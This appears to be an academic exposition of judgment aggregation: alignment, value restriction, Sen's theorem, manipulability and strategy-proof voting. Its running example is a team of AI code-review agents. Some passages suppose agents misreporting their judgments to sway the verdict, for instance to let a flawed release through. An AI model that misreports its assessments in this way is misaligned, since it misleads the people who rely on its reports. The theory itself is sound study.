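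Rothstein's order restriction is the equivalent of alignment for preferences. It requires that the voters can be placed in a row so that, for any two options x and y, those who prefer x are all on one side of those who prefer y. Dietrich and List show that this is the same as alignment when each ranking is written as a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y". Single-crossing is a special case in which the options also have an order and, along the row of voters, preferences between any two options only switch from the lower to the higher.

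Single-peaked preferences need not be aligned. Suppose four agents rank budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 engineer-days for fixing a flaw, from best to worst, as follows:

- 2, 3, 1, 4
- 2, 3, 4, 1
- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 3, 2, 4, 1

All four rankings are single-peaked. But on the statements "2 is better than 3" and "1 is better than 4", the agents vote YY, YN, NY and NN, which rules out unidimensional alignment. Aligned preferences need not be single-peaked either. The rankings xyz, zxy and zyx are aligned in that order, and the majority ranking is the middle one, zxy. They are not single-peaked, because each option is last for somebody, and single-peaked preferences over three options never put the middle option last.

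For judgments, Dietrich and List compare alignment with three other conditions, each of which also makes majority verdicts consistent when the members' ballots are.

| Condition | Who or what stands in the row | What must form an unbroken block |
|---|---|---|
| Single-plateaued | Propositions | The propositions that a member accepts |
| Single-canyoned | Propositions | The propositions that a member does not accept |
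| Unidimensionally ordered | Members | The members who accept a proposition |
| Unidimensionally aligned | Members | The members who accept a proposition, with the block reaching one end of the row |

Majority judgment is consistent on single-plateaued profiles, and the proof does not rely on a middle member. Any two majorities share a member, so at least one person accepts both the leftmost and the rightmost propositions that a majority accepts. The propositions each person accepts form an unbroken block, so this person also accepts all the propositions in between. Everything the majority accepts is therefore part of one person's consistent judgments.

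If every ballot is complete, the four conditions are equivalent. In a unidimensionally ordered profile of complete ballots, the members who accept a proposition and those who accept its negation form two unbroken blocks that together fill the row, so one block is on the left and the other on the right, which makes the profile unidimensionally aligned. In a single-plateaued profile, complete ballots are blocks of equal length in the order of propositions, so if the members are lined up by where their blocks begin, those who accept a given proposition stand next to each other. For example, the ballots YY, YN and NN are each a block of three when the propositions are ordered b, c, a, not-b, not-c, not-a.

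When members may leave questions open, alignment still implies the other three conditions, and single-canyoned profiles are still single-plateaued, but no other implication among the four holds. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a political dispute in which a stands for "a growth in government expenditure is acceptable" and b for "defence spending should be increased". The members are ordered from left-wing to right-wing.

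| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| b | no | no view | yes | yes | yes |
| a implies b | no | no | yes | yes | no view |

This profile is unidimensionally ordered, since the supporters of each proposition stand next to one another in the row, and so do the supporters of its negation. It is not aligned, because only members 3 and 4 accept the implication and neither is at an end of the row. Propositions a and b each have a majority, with three votes, but neither the implication nor its negation has more than two. The majority verdict is consistent, but it is only part of the ballot of member 3, the middle member. If member 5 also accepted the implication, the profile would be aligned and the group would adopt member 3's entire ballot.

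### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List describes a group whose members place themselves on a single dimension, say from most liberal to most conservative. Each proposition has a threshold on that dimension, and everyone on one side accepts the proposition while everyone on the other side rejects it. Any such group is unidimensionally aligned. Its members may disagree about the propositions but still agree on the dimension that divides them. Dietrich and List call this meta-agreement, as opposed to substantive agreement on which judgments to hold.

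For instance, the review agents might differ only in how cautious they are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose an agent accepts a (the code has a flaw) if its caution is at least 3, and b (an attacker can reach the flaw) if its caution is at least 6. Five agents with caution levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 then vote NN, YN, YN, YY and YY. Nobody votes NY, because an agent cautious enough to accept b is also cautious enough to accept a. The team's verdict is YN, the same as the ballot of the agent at 5.

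Such agreement is enough for alignment but isn't required. Alignment depends only on the ballots, so a group can be aligned by coincidence, and alignment is weak evidence that the members share a view of what they are arguing about.

Members who differ along a single dimension can still reach inconsistent majority judgments if one of the questions asks about the middle of that dimension. Suppose three agents agree that they differ only about how severe a flaw is, and would grade it 0, 1 and 2. They vote on whether the severity is at least 1, whether it is below 2, and whether it is exactly 1. Their votes are NYN, YYY and YNN, so the majority holds that the severity is at least 1 and below 2 but is not 1. List's account rules this out by requiring the two ends of the dimension to give opposite answers on any proposition that divides the members, whereas here both ends say no to "exactly 1".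 For a group with one clear line of disagreement, it is therefore better to ask about thresholds than about exact values.

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, ask how often disputes about vague words have only one dimension. Different ways of drawing the line take the place of voters. If "bald" is the only vague word, the ways of drawing the line can be ordered by how much hair a person may have and still count as bald. They consider it conceivable that alignment holds in such a case, but they call it "a very demanding condition" and see no reason to expect it when there are several vague words or several sources of disagreement.

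When there are two words, one standard may be generous with "bald" and strict with "tall", another the reverse, and others generous or strict with both. If the sentences include "bald and tall", three of these standards are enough to break the alignment.

Even "bald" alone can break alignment if the sentences can be complex. List and colleagues assume for their main results that the set of sentences is closed under "and" and "not". The set then includes "a man with 1,000 hairs is bald and a man with 5,000 hairs is not", which is true only on standards that fall between those two numbers. For any three different standards, some sentence is true on the middle one and false on the other two. Under that assumption, alignment is possible only if there are at most two different standards, so the condition is even more demanding than their remark suggests.

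The objection is serious but less sweeping for a court or a review team, because such groups vote on a short list of questions. A team that votes on a, b and c can have three different ballots and still be aligned, but not if its members differ independently on both premises. If one agent is good at spotting flaws and another knows more about how attackers get in, their disagreements have two sources, and the three troublesome ballots can easily occur together.

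Dietrich and List consider a single order too restrictive for a long agenda. They imagine a group that debates whether carbon emissions will make hurricanes more frequent and whether rising emissions call for a carbon tax. Each debate may have its own dimension, and a person can be on the left in one and on the right in the other. They therefore let the order vary between sets of linked questions. Their most general condition, value restriction, requires no order.

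## Value restriction and the weaker conditions on ballots

Dietrich and List's climate debate shows how much a single order can ask of a group. Their agenda has five propositions:

- a: CO2 emissions will rise dramatically.
- b: hurricanes will become twice as frequent.
- c: there should be a carbon tax that rises over time.
- a implies b.
- a implies c.

Suppose that all five members of a panel expect emissions to rise, and that each accepts an implication exactly when they accept its consequence.

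| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (5–0) |
| b, and a implies b | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes (3–2) |
| c, and a implies c | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes (3–2) |

Members 1, 2 and 3 accept b, and members 1, 2 and 4 accept c. If the panel were aligned, its five members could stand in a row with each of these trios filling one end. The trios cannot fill the same end, because they are different. They cannot fill opposite ends either, because they would then share only the middle member, and they share both 1 and 2. The panel is therefore not aligned.

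Within each debate, though, the members can stand in a row, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the science and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on the policy. Dietrich and List's local version of alignment requires only that such a row exist for each minimal inconsistent set, taken together with the negations of its members, and the rows may differ. List's earlier proposal, to split the agenda into parts that share no basic propositions, would not help this panel, because both debates involve a.

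Local alignment is enough for consistency because an inconsistent majority verdict always contains a minimal inconsistent set. The members are aligned on that set, so the majority cannot accept all of it. The middle member of each row still determines the verdict on that row's questions, but may be a different person in each row, as with member 3 on the science and member 4 on the policy.

Whether two debates are separate depends on the logic as well as the topic. On the subjunctive reading of "implies" described earlier, the only minimal inconsistent sets with more than two propositions are {a, a implies b, not-b} and {a, a implies c, not-c}. In classical logic, anyone who denies that a implies b must accept a. This creates a third set, {not-(a implies b), a implies c, not-c}, which mixes science with policy. The five members cannot stand in one row on its questions.

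### A pair that nobody accepts together

Value restriction requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. It does not require members or propositions to be ordered. The two propositions cannot both win a majority, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both. This holds for groups of any size, even if some members abstain.

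For the review team, the set to check is {a, b, not-c}. Each of its three pairs appears on only one ballot, YY, YN or NY. Value restriction therefore holds exactly when at least one of these ballots is absent, which is also when the team is aligned. For example, the team meets it if no agent believes there is a flaw that attackers cannot reach, whatever else the agents disagree about. Value restriction is no more permissive than alignment on this agenda because a single minimal inconsistent set involves all three questions.

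Alignment implies value restriction. In an aligned profile, the members who accept a given proposition stand next to one another in the row. If every two propositions in a minimal inconsistent set had a supporter in common, every two of their blocks of supporters would overlap. Because the blocks lie in one row, they would then all share at least one place, namely the left end of the block that starts furthest to the right. The member standing there would accept the whole inconsistent set, which no consistent member does. The same argument, applied to each minimal inconsistent set in its own row, shows that local alignment also implies value restriction.

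Value restriction also covers the agendas on which majority judgment is consistent whatever the ballots. If an agenda has the median property, every minimal inconsistent set is a pair that no consistent member accepts in full, so every profile satisfies value restriction. On any other agenda, the three-ballot construction described earlier produces a profile that violates it.

Under value restriction, the majority judgment may no longer match any agent's ballot. For example, if three agents each deny a different one of three unlinked flaws and accept the other two, their ballots satisfy value restriction, but the majority accepts all three flaws, which no agent does.

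List and colleagues offer value restriction and alignment as conditions under which a majority of ways of drawing the line could settle whether a vague sentence is true. Value restriction is much weaker than alignment only when the agenda is a limited list of questions. If the agenda is closed under "and" and "not", value restriction is as demanding as alignment, because any three different ballots violate both. For ballots 1, 2 and 3, the agenda contains a sentence that amounts to "ballot 1 or ballot 2 is right", and similar sentences for the other two pairs of ballots. Any two of these sentences appear together on one of the ballots, but all three cannot be true at once.

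### Rankings and Sen's condition

Value restriction can hold even when local alignment fails. Suppose a team ranks three options: postponing the release (x), releasing with a patch (y), and releasing with the vulnerable feature switched off (z). Agents who want to postpone put x first, agents who want to release put x last, and members of either group may rank y and z in either order.

| Ranking, best to worst | x better than y | x better than z | y better than z |
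|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | yes | yes | yes |
| xzy | yes | yes | no |
| yzx | no | no | yes |
| zyx | no | no | no |

The first two columns always agree, and the third varies independently of them, so all four combinations of answers occur. As before, this rules out a single row. Using a separate row for each minimal inconsistent set doesn't help, because the three comparisons (x better than y, y better than z, z better than x) all belong to one such set.

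Value restriction holds nonetheless, because nobody ranks x in the middle. One majority cycle would require some agent to prefer z to x and x to y, and the opposite cycle would require some agent to prefer y to x and x to z. Either agent would rank x in the middle, so neither cycle can occur and majority voting gives a proper ranking. If five agents vote xyz, xzy, yzx, zyx and zyx, majorities of three to two place both forms of release (y and z) above postponement (x) and place z above y, so the team's ranking is zyx.

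Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) introduced value restriction for rankings. It requires any three options to include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last. Elsholtz and List's *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (2005) makes it easier to see why the condition works. It sorts the six possible rankings of three options into two groups, {xyz, yzx, zxy} and {xzy, zyx, yxz}, so that each option takes each place once in each group. Value restriction holds exactly when each group has at least one ranking that no voter holds. The missing rankings determine which option is never ranked in which place.

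| Missing rankings | xzy | zyx | yxz |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | x never first | y never middle | z never last |
| yzx | z never middle | x never last | y never first |
| zxy | y never last | z never first | x never middle |

Each ranking in a group contains exactly two of the three comparisons in one cycle. If nobody holds one of these rankings, then nobody accepts both of its comparisons from that cycle, as value restriction requires. With more than three options, there are also longer cycles, but Dietrich and List prove by induction that they contain such a pair too. For complete rankings, the two conditions are equivalent.

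The three kinds of entry in the table correspond to older conditions that Sen's generalises. If preferences are single-peaked, some option in every three is never ranked last. If they are single-caved, meaning that each voter has a least favourite position on a line and prefers options further from it, some option in every three is never ranked first. "Never middle" is Inada's separability into two groups, as in the release decision.

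The "never first" and "never last" cases each leave four rankings that can be arranged in one row. In the three "never middle" cases, any three of the four remaining rankings can be arranged this way, but all four cannot. Later research on rankings makes the same distinction. A set of rankings is a Condorcet domain if majority voting produces no cycles whenever an odd number of voters choose from it. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) uses "peak-pit" only for Condorcet domains in which any three options include one that is never ranked first, or never ranked last, among the three.

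The table lists the largest number of different rankings that a profile can contain under each condition, from *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022).

| Options | All rankings | Value-restricted | Single-peaked | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |

The last column follows from a count. Along an aligned row, each comparison between two options can change only once. Six options give 15 comparisons, so the row contains at most 16 different rankings. Value restriction allows up to 45, almost three times as many, but this is still a small share of the 720 possible rankings.

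### The exact condition counts votes

Value restriction is still stronger than consistency requires. Dietrich and List state that the majority verdict is consistent if and only if every minimal inconsistent set contains a proposition that lacks a majority. This follows from the definitions, since the verdict is inconsistent exactly when it contains a minimal inconsistent set.

The exact condition depends on how many agents cast each ballot, whereas the others depend only on which patterns of acceptance occur. Consider two review teams of five. The team from the previous section has three YY ballots, one YN and one NY, and its verdict is consistent. The other team has one YY ballot, two YN and two NY. It accepts a and b by three to two but rejects c by four to one, so its verdict is inconsistent. The same three ballots occur in both teams, so a condition that depends only on which ballots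 occur must hold for both teams or for neither.

Elsholtz and List argue that this leaves little room for improvement on Sen's condition. They call a condition simple if it depends only on which rankings occur and not on how many voters hold them, and they suggest that Sen's is the most general simple condition. Elkind and colleagues support this view by noting that a profile must satisfy value restriction if its majority ranking stays free of cycles however many voters hold each of its rankings.

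Value restriction can exclude many sets of ballots that produce no majority cycle. Five voters can rank three options in 7,776 ways, called profiles. Value restriction excludes 2,460 of these profiles, but only 540 of the excluded profiles produce a cycle.

For rankings, Elsholtz and List also prove a counting test, a version of a result by Miller. For each of the three rankings in one of the two groups above, the test uses the number of voters who hold it minus the number who hold its reverse (xyz against zyx, for instance). The majority follows that group's cycle exactly when all three differences are positive and each is less than half of their sum, which means they could be the side lengths of a triangle.

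By the same arithmetic, a review team with an odd number of members contradicts itself exactly when three numbers could be the side lengths of a triangle: the number of YN ballots, the number of NY ballots, and the number of YY ballots minus the number of NN ballots. The team with three YY ballots has 1, 1 and 3, which cannot form a triangle, but the other team has 2, 2 and 1, which can.

A group can apply such a test only after the votes are in, and by then it can look at the verdict itself. With a condition on patterns, the group can have a reason before the vote to expect the condition to hold. Dietrich and List use this point to defend the stronger conditions, each of which describes a kind of agreement within the group. Value restriction is the hardest of these to interpret, because the members may agree only in not accepting both propositions of some pair, and the pair may differ for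 every minimal inconsistent set.

If all ballots are complete, the conditions form a chain in which each one implies the next.

| Condition, strongest first | What it requires | Profile that meets it but not the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Unidimensional alignment | One row of members for all questions | |
| Local alignment | A row for each minimal inconsistent set | The climate panel |
| Value restriction | In each minimal inconsistent set, a pair that nobody accepts together | xyz, xzy, yzx, zyx |
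| Exact condition | In each minimal inconsistent set, a proposition without a majority | YY, YY, YY, YN, NY |

The three conditions that the previous section compared with alignment are on the first line of the chain, and their local versions are on the second. Each of them implies value restriction, even when members may leave questions open.

### Fewer sets to check

A long agenda can have many minimal inconsistent sets, some of which are redundant if every ballot is complete. For example, {a, a implies b, b implies c, not-c} is redundant because its first two members imply b, and {b, b implies c, not-c} is already inconsistent.

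Dietrich and List call an inconsistent set of propositions reducible if there is a smaller inconsistent set in which every proposition not in the original follows from a subset of the original that omits at least two members. Otherwise, the original set is irreducible. For complete ballots, it is enough to check local alignment or value restriction on the irreducible sets.

This is because a complete and inconsistent verdict always contains an irreducible set. Suppose a smallest inconsistent part of the verdict could be reduced to a smaller inconsistent set. The verdict cannot contain all of that smaller set, so it lacks some proposition p in the set and, being complete, contains not-p. But p follows from a portion of the original part that leaves out at least two members. Adding not-p to that portion gives an inconsistent part of the verdict smaller than the original, which is a contradiction.

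For rankings, the irreducible sets are the cycles of at most three options. The four agents from the previous section ranked budgets of one to four engineer-days as 2314, 2341, 3214 and 3241. They meet local alignment if only the irreducible sets count. On any three budgets they hold only two different rankings, so they can be ordered with the supporters of each comparison on one side and its opponents on the other. They fail local alignment if every cycle counts, because the cycle in which 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1, 1 beats 4 and 4 beats 2 is also a minimal inconsistent set. The agents split in all four ways on two of its comparisons, 2 against 3 and 1 against 4.

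The shortcut fails when members abstain. Suppose three agents compare four options, w, x, y and z, as follows:

- Agent 1 prefers w to x, x to y, and y to z.
- Agent 2 prefers x to y, y to z, and z to w.
- Agent 3 prefers y to z, z to w, and w to x.

None of the voters states a preference between w and y or between x and z. Any cycle of three options would include one of these missing comparisons, so every irreducible set contains a pair of propositions that nobody accepts together. Yet majorities prefer w to x, x to y, y to z and z to w, which is a cycle of four options.

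### Why abstentions matter for the uniqueness of majority voting

Dietrich and List's theorem that majority voting is the only consistent rule of its kind, described in the previous section, applies to what they call minimally rich domains. For every proposition p, these domains include the profiles in which each member accepts only p, only not-p, or nothing. Such profiles are aligned, since the supporters of p can stand on the left, the supporters of not-p on the right, and everyone else in between. Every condition in the chain therefore allows them, as long as members may abstain.

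May's 1952 theorem characterises majority voting for a single yes-or-no choice, but it assumes that extra support for an answer never hurts that answer. Dietrich and List use the abstentions in place of this assumption.

The minority rule accepts any answer that fewer than half the agents accept. If an odd number of agents must all answer a single question, this rule is consistent, treats the agents alike, and is neutral between yes and no. Only May's assumption excludes it. But if agents can abstain, and one of three accepts p while the other two abstain, then fewer than half accept p and fewer than half accept not-p. The minority rule therefore accepts both, which is a contradiction.

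The theorem therefore does not cover teams whose agents must answer every question. But on linked questions such as a, b and c, the minority rule fails even without abstentions. With the ballots YY, YN and NN, it would reject a and accept c, which would block flawless code.

The theorem's second limit concerns group size. With an even number of members, majority voting violates neutrality as Dietrich and List define it. If only one half of the group accepts a proposition in one profile and only the other half accepts it in another, neutrality requires it to pass in exactly one of the two, but under majority voting it fails in both. They note that a slightly weaker version of neutrality avoids the problem.

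## When no member gains by misreporting a judgment

Alignment and value restriction are conditions on the ballots members cast, and members can cast ballots that don't match their beliefs. A consistent verdict based on false ballots is of little use to a court or review team that wants to act on what its members think.

In 2007 Dietrich and List distinguished a member's opportunity to improve the verdict by misreporting a judgment from the incentive to do so. The opportunity depends only on the voting rule, while the incentive also depends on what the member wants.

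Under premise-based voting, a member can gain by misreporting a judgment. Suppose the three review agents hold the views YY, YN and NY on a and b, and the team votes on a and b and derives c. If all three vote honestly, both premises pass and the team blocks the release. Agent 3 thinks the release should go ahead. If it votes NN instead of NY, b fails and the team lets the release through. Agent 2 can get the same result by rejecting a. Neither agent can gain this way under conclusion-based voting, because the team votes only on c and both already vote against it.

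### Opportunities to manipulate

Take a member who disagrees with the group's verdict on some proposition p. A voting rule is manipulable if, in some profile, such a member could bring the verdict on p over to the member's own view by submitting a different ballot while everyone else's ballot stays the same. The new profile must also belong to the rule's domain. If this never happens, the rule is non-manipulable. Dietrich and List connect this to two other properties:

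- Independence: whether the group accepts p depends only on which members accept p.
- Monotonicity: if the group accepts p, it still does so when one more member comes to accept p.

Premise-based voting violates independence. When agent 3 switches from NY to NN, nobody's answer on c changes, but the verdict on c does.

Majority voting has both properties, and a count of votes shows why it is non-manipulable. Suppose k of n members accept p.

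- If a member accepts p and the group rejects it, then k is at most n/2, and that includes the member's own vote. A different ballot leaves p with k votes or k − 1, so p still fails.
- If a member rejects p and the group accepts it, then k is more than n/2 without the member's vote. A different ballot leaves p with k votes or k + 1, so p still passes.

Majority voting on a proposition p counts only the members' judgments on p. A member who misreports their judgment on p can therefore only push the verdict on p away from their own view.

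The vote-counting argument against misreporting holds even when the majority verdict is contradictory, as it is on the ballots YY, YN and NY. But a group with a contradictory verdict needs a rule to repair it, which can make the verdict on one proposition depend on the votes on others. So a group whose members vote honestly can use majority voting only when its verdicts are also consistent.

Dietrich and List prove that when every profile of complete and consistent ballots is in the domain, a rule is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic. The "if" direction generalises the count above. For the "only if" direction, suppose the same members accept p in two profiles, but the group accepts p in only one of them. If we change the first profile into the second one ballot at a time, the verdict on p must change at some step, although the member whose ballot changed has the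 same view on p before and after. That member disagrees with the verdict under one of the two ballots and could reverse it by submitting the other, so the rule is manipulable.

### Why some agendas leave only dictators

This equivalence leads to an impossibility theorem for path-connected agendas. Proposition p conditionally entails q if p and some other propositions on the agenda together entail q, and those other propositions are consistent with each of p and not-q separately. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition on it to any other, leaving aside tautologies and contradictions.

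The review team's agenda is path-connected if the agents also vote on the connection rule. For instance, a forces c once b and the rule are granted, and c forces the rule once a and b are granted. Dietrich and List show that on a path-connected agenda, only dictatorships meet all of these conditions:

- The rule handles every profile of complete and consistent ballots.
- Its verdicts are complete and consistent.
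- Each proposition that could be true or false passes in some profile and fails in another.
- The rule is non-manipulable.

The theorem is the judgment counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a rule that chooses one winner from three or more options is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, provided voters may have any preferences.

The review team's questions show how the proof works. Because the rule is non-manipulable, it is independent and monotonic, so each proposition has winning coalitions, the sets of members whose support is enough to pass it. The links between propositions make these coalitions the same for every proposition. Suppose coalition C can pass a, its members vote YY, everyone else votes NY, and all members accept the connection rule. The group accepts b and the connection rule because everyone does, and it accepts a because C does. It must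 then accept c, which only C supports, so C can also pass c.

Now suppose that coalitions C and D both win but the members they share do not. Let the shared members reject a and accept b, the rest of D accept a and reject b, and everyone outside D accept both. Everyone outside the overlap then accepts a, and they win because the overlap does not. The group accepts b, since all of C supports it, and not-c, since exactly the members of D support it. These judgments contradict the connection rule, which the group also accepts. So the overlap of any two winning coalitions also wins, and so does the overlap of all of them. A member of that last overlap belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing passes without this member's support. Since the group must accept either p or not-p, it always agrees with this member.

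If the connection rule is fixed, as it usually is for the review team, the theorem does not apply. Given not-c, a yes to a forces a no to b, but no chain leads from a no to a yes. This allows the rule described earlier, which answers no to everything unless the members unanimously say yes and is also non-manipulable.

The last step of the proof needs a profile that contains YY, YN and NY. A domain restriction removes such profiles, which makes majority voting consistent. Majority voting stays independent and monotonic on the remaining profiles, and these two properties guarantee non-manipulability on any domain. With an odd number of members, its verdicts are also complete. Dietrich and List make this point for unidimensional alignment, and it holds for the weaker conditions too.

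### What members want

To move from opportunities for manipulation to incentives for it, Dietrich and List give each member a preference over the verdicts the group might reach. They warn that a member's ballot does not determine this preference. In their example, the owner of an oil company believes that CO2 emissions lead to global warming but would pay less tax if the group denied it.

A group is safest from misreporting when members want its verdict to be close to their own ballots. One verdict is at least as close to a member's ballot as another if it agrees with the ballot wherever the other does. For a member with ballot YY, the verdict NY is closer than NN, because NY agrees with the ballot on b and NN agrees on nothing. NY and YN are not comparable, since each agrees on a premise where the other does not. A member's preference respects closeness if, whenever one verdict is at least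 as close to the ballot as another, the member likes it at least as much. Members can still weigh the propositions as they please, for example by counting disagreements or by caring mostly about b.

A rule is strategy-proof for all preferences that respect closeness if and only if it is non-manipulable. Suppose the rule is non-manipulable. If misreporting would make the verdict on a proposition match a member's true judgment, then reporting honestly would too. The honest outcome is therefore at least as close to the member's true judgments, so the member likes it at least as much. Conversely, suppose a member can manipulate the verdict on a proposition p. A member who cares only about p would gain by doing so, and such a preference respects closeness.

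A member can gain by misreporting even when each member likes its own honest ballot best. Suppose three agents hold the views YY, YN and NN, which are aligned, so the honest majority verdict is YN. The first agent most wants the team to block the release, but if the release is going out anyway, it would rather the team record no flaw than record one and leave it in place. By voting NN, it changes the verdict to NN, which it prefers. Its preference does not respect closeness, because YN agrees with its honest ballot on a and NN agrees with it on nothing.

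#### Members who care only about the conclusion

A member may care only that the group's verdict on c matches its own view. This preference respects closeness, so the guarantee for majority voting still holds. Only the member's vote on c affects that verdict, and an honest vote already supports the member's view.

Under premise-based voting, such a member does best to vote YY if it accepts c and NN if it rejects c, whatever it believes about the premises. If all members do this, each premise gets as many votes as c would get in a direct vote. Dietrich and List conclude that for such members, premise-based and conclusion-based voting give the same verdict on c. However, the recorded reasons can differ from what the members believe. With the views YY, YN and NY, the team would report that there is no flaw and that an attacker could not reach it, although two of the three agents believe the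 opposite on each point.

Under majority voting, a member who cares only about c gains nothing by lying about the reason a, but loses nothing either. If agents hold the views YY, YN and NN on a and c, and the second carelessly votes NN, the verdict on c stays the same but the team no longer records a flaw. A group that relies on the reasons needs members who care about them at least a little.

#### Members who want the group to be wrong

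The guarantee fails for members like the oil-company owner. Suppose two review agents believe YY and one believes NN, so honest voting blocks the release. One of the first two wants the release to go ahead regardless, so it votes NN. That leaves c with one vote, and the release goes ahead. Majority voting is still non-manipulable, because the lie moved the verdict away from what the agent believes.

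No reasonable change of voting rule solves this problem. Even a dictatorship fails, since a dictator who believes p but wants the group to deny it will vote against p. It helps if members want the group to reach the truth and believe their own judgments are true. Dietrich and List point out that members who share goals and disagree only about the facts may also want the group to adopt their judgments. They regard the motives of a given group's members as an empirical question.

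| What the member wants | Majority vote on each proposition | Premise-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict close to its own ballot | Cannot gain by lying | May gain |
| Its own view on c, whatever the reasons | Cannot gain by lying | May gain |
| Its own views on a and b, whatever happens to c | Cannot gain by lying | Cannot gain by lying |
| Its own ballot, but otherwise a verdict further from it | May gain | May gain |
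| A verdict it believes to be false | May gain | May gain |

### Ballot lists that do not depend on the other members

A domain restriction also has to fit the way people vote. As Dietrich and List point out, a voting procedure gives each member a list of admissible ballots and cannot remove a ballot from the list because of what the others have chosen. A domain that fits this description is a product domain, which contains every combination of ballots from the members' lists.

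The aligned profiles do not form a product domain. In the three-member review team, each agent casts each of the four ballots in at least one aligned profile. If the aligned profiles formed a product domain, every agent's list would contain all four ballots and the domain would contain all 64 profiles, but only 58 are aligned. For example, if agents 1 and 2 vote YY and YN, agent 3 can vote anything except NY, but if they both vote YY, agent 3 can also vote NY.

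The proof that a non-manipulable rule must be independent replaces ballots one at a time, and outside a product domain the intermediate profiles may not all be in the domain. For instance, if a domain has only two profiles, which differ in two members' ballots, no single member can turn one into the other, so every rule is non-manipulable on it. Eckert and Herzberg (2009) show in *It all depends on independence* that the proof works on any product domain in which all members have the same list. The guarantee for majority voting does not require a product domain, because an independent and monotonic rule is non-manipulable on every domain.

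Without a product domain, a vote is also not strictly a game, since the moves open to one player depend on what the others do. Saporiti and Tohmé (2003), in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, deal with this by defining conditional strategy-proofness. It requires that members gain nothing by misreporting whenever they are able to tell the truth, meaning that their true preference and the others' declarations together form a profile in the domain.

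#### Building a list

A group can turn alignment into a product domain by fixing the admissible ballots in advance. Dietrich and List do this by taking any aligned profile and letting every member choose freely among its ballots. Every resulting profile is aligned, because the members can be put in the same order as the ballots they chose. For the review team, the longest lists this produces are the three rows found earlier, each of which leaves out one of YY, YN and NY. With three members, each list allows 27 profiles.

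Value restriction gives a more flexible method. For each minimal inconsistent set, the group chooses one pair of propositions that no ballot may contain together. For the review team, this produces the same three lists.

With more questions, forbidding pairs leaves members more choice than requiring alignment. Suppose the team reviews two unrelated flaws, each with its own a, b and c. There are 16 consistent ballots. Forbidding one pair for each flaw leaves three ballots per flaw and nine in all. An aligned list can contain at most five. Along an aligned row, the answer to each of the four premises changes at most once, and the premises determine the conclusions, so the ballot changes at most four times.

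Dietrich and List report that, when all members have the same list, no recipe is more general than forbidding one pair in each minimal inconsistent set. Any product domain that guarantees complete and consistent majority verdicts, and cannot be enlarged without losing that guarantee, has a list built this way. If the list instead allowed every pair from an inconsistent set of three propositions, members could cast the three ballots that produce the contradiction described earlier.

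The exact condition for consistency cannot be written as a list of allowed ballots, because it depends on how many members cast each ballot, and no member can check that before voting.

### Members whose view is not on the list

A fixed list of allowed ballots can prevent honest members from voting honestly. If the review team adopts {YY, YN, NN}, an agent that believes an attacker could reach the suspect line but sees no flaw there must misreport, because no ballot on the list matches its view. Strategy-proofness doesn't help this agent, because the property only compares honest ballots with dishonest ones, and the agent has no honest ballot to cast.

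The agent may also have to guess how the others will vote. Suppose it cares more about b than about c, and its true view is NY. If the others vote YY and YN, it does best by voting YY, because b then passes. If the others vote YN and NN, it does best by voting NN, because the verdict is then NN, which matches its view on a and c. The list was supposed to remove this kind of calculation, but it reintroduces it for this agent.

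The objection has no force when nobody could sensibly hold the missing view. The severity questions exclude a ballot that accepts "at least 3" and rejects "at least 2", but no honest agent would want to cast it. Forbidden pairs affect a group in the same way as constraints of this kind. The majority verdict is always on the list, and the list has the structure that the median property describes, so the group has in effect changed its agenda. For the review team, the list {YY, YN, NN} is equivalent to the earlier chain of questions, which also excluded NY.

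NY is a reasonable view about a piece of code, though, so the list could keep an agent on this team from reporting what it believes. The team can instead leave all four ballots available and treat alignment as a prediction about what the agents will believe. Since majority voting decides each proposition by its own votes, an agent that wants a verdict close to its ballot still gains nothing by lying as long as the ballots are aligned. If the prediction is wrong, the team may get a contradictory verdict. This still seems better for a review team, because the team would notice a contradiction but not a view that the list kept agents from reporting.

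### Members who rank whole verdicts

So far members have submitted only ballots. Nehring and Puppe show in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that a group can gain little by also asking for second choices or for how strongly members feel.

In their model, a group chooses one outcome from a set, and each outcome has a list of yes-or-no properties. One outcome lies between two others if it has every property that those two share. A member's preference is generalized single-peaked if the member has a favourite outcome and prefers an outcome y to a different outcome z whenever y lies between the favourite and z. If the outcomes are ballots and the properties are their answers, the member prefers y to z whenever y agrees with the member's own ballot on every question where z does.

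Nehring and Puppe prove that if every outcome can win and the set of admissible rankings is rich enough, a strategy-proof rule uses only the members' favourite outcomes, even when members submit complete rankings. The rule must also decide each property by a separate vote in which extra support for the property never counts against it.

When the outcomes lie on a line and the properties are of the form "at least this far to the right", the model admits the single-peaked preferences. When the properties are independent, it admits the separable preferences, in which a member's preferred answer on one question does not depend on the answers to the others. When the properties are "is x" and "is not x" for each outcome x, no outcome lies between two others, so members may hold any ranking. In later work Nehring and Puppe show that the only strategy-proof rules for a set of outcomes are dictatorial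 exactly when chains of conditional entailment connect all its properties. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which members may hold any ranking.

Nehring and Puppe show that only median spaces allow a strategy-proof rule that is neutral and not a dictatorship. On such a space, the majority verdict of three members lies between each pair of their favourites, so every member prefers it to the other two members' favourites. If three agents would grade a flaw 0, 1 and 3, the verdict is 1, and a proposal to replace it with 0 or 3 would lose by two votes to one.

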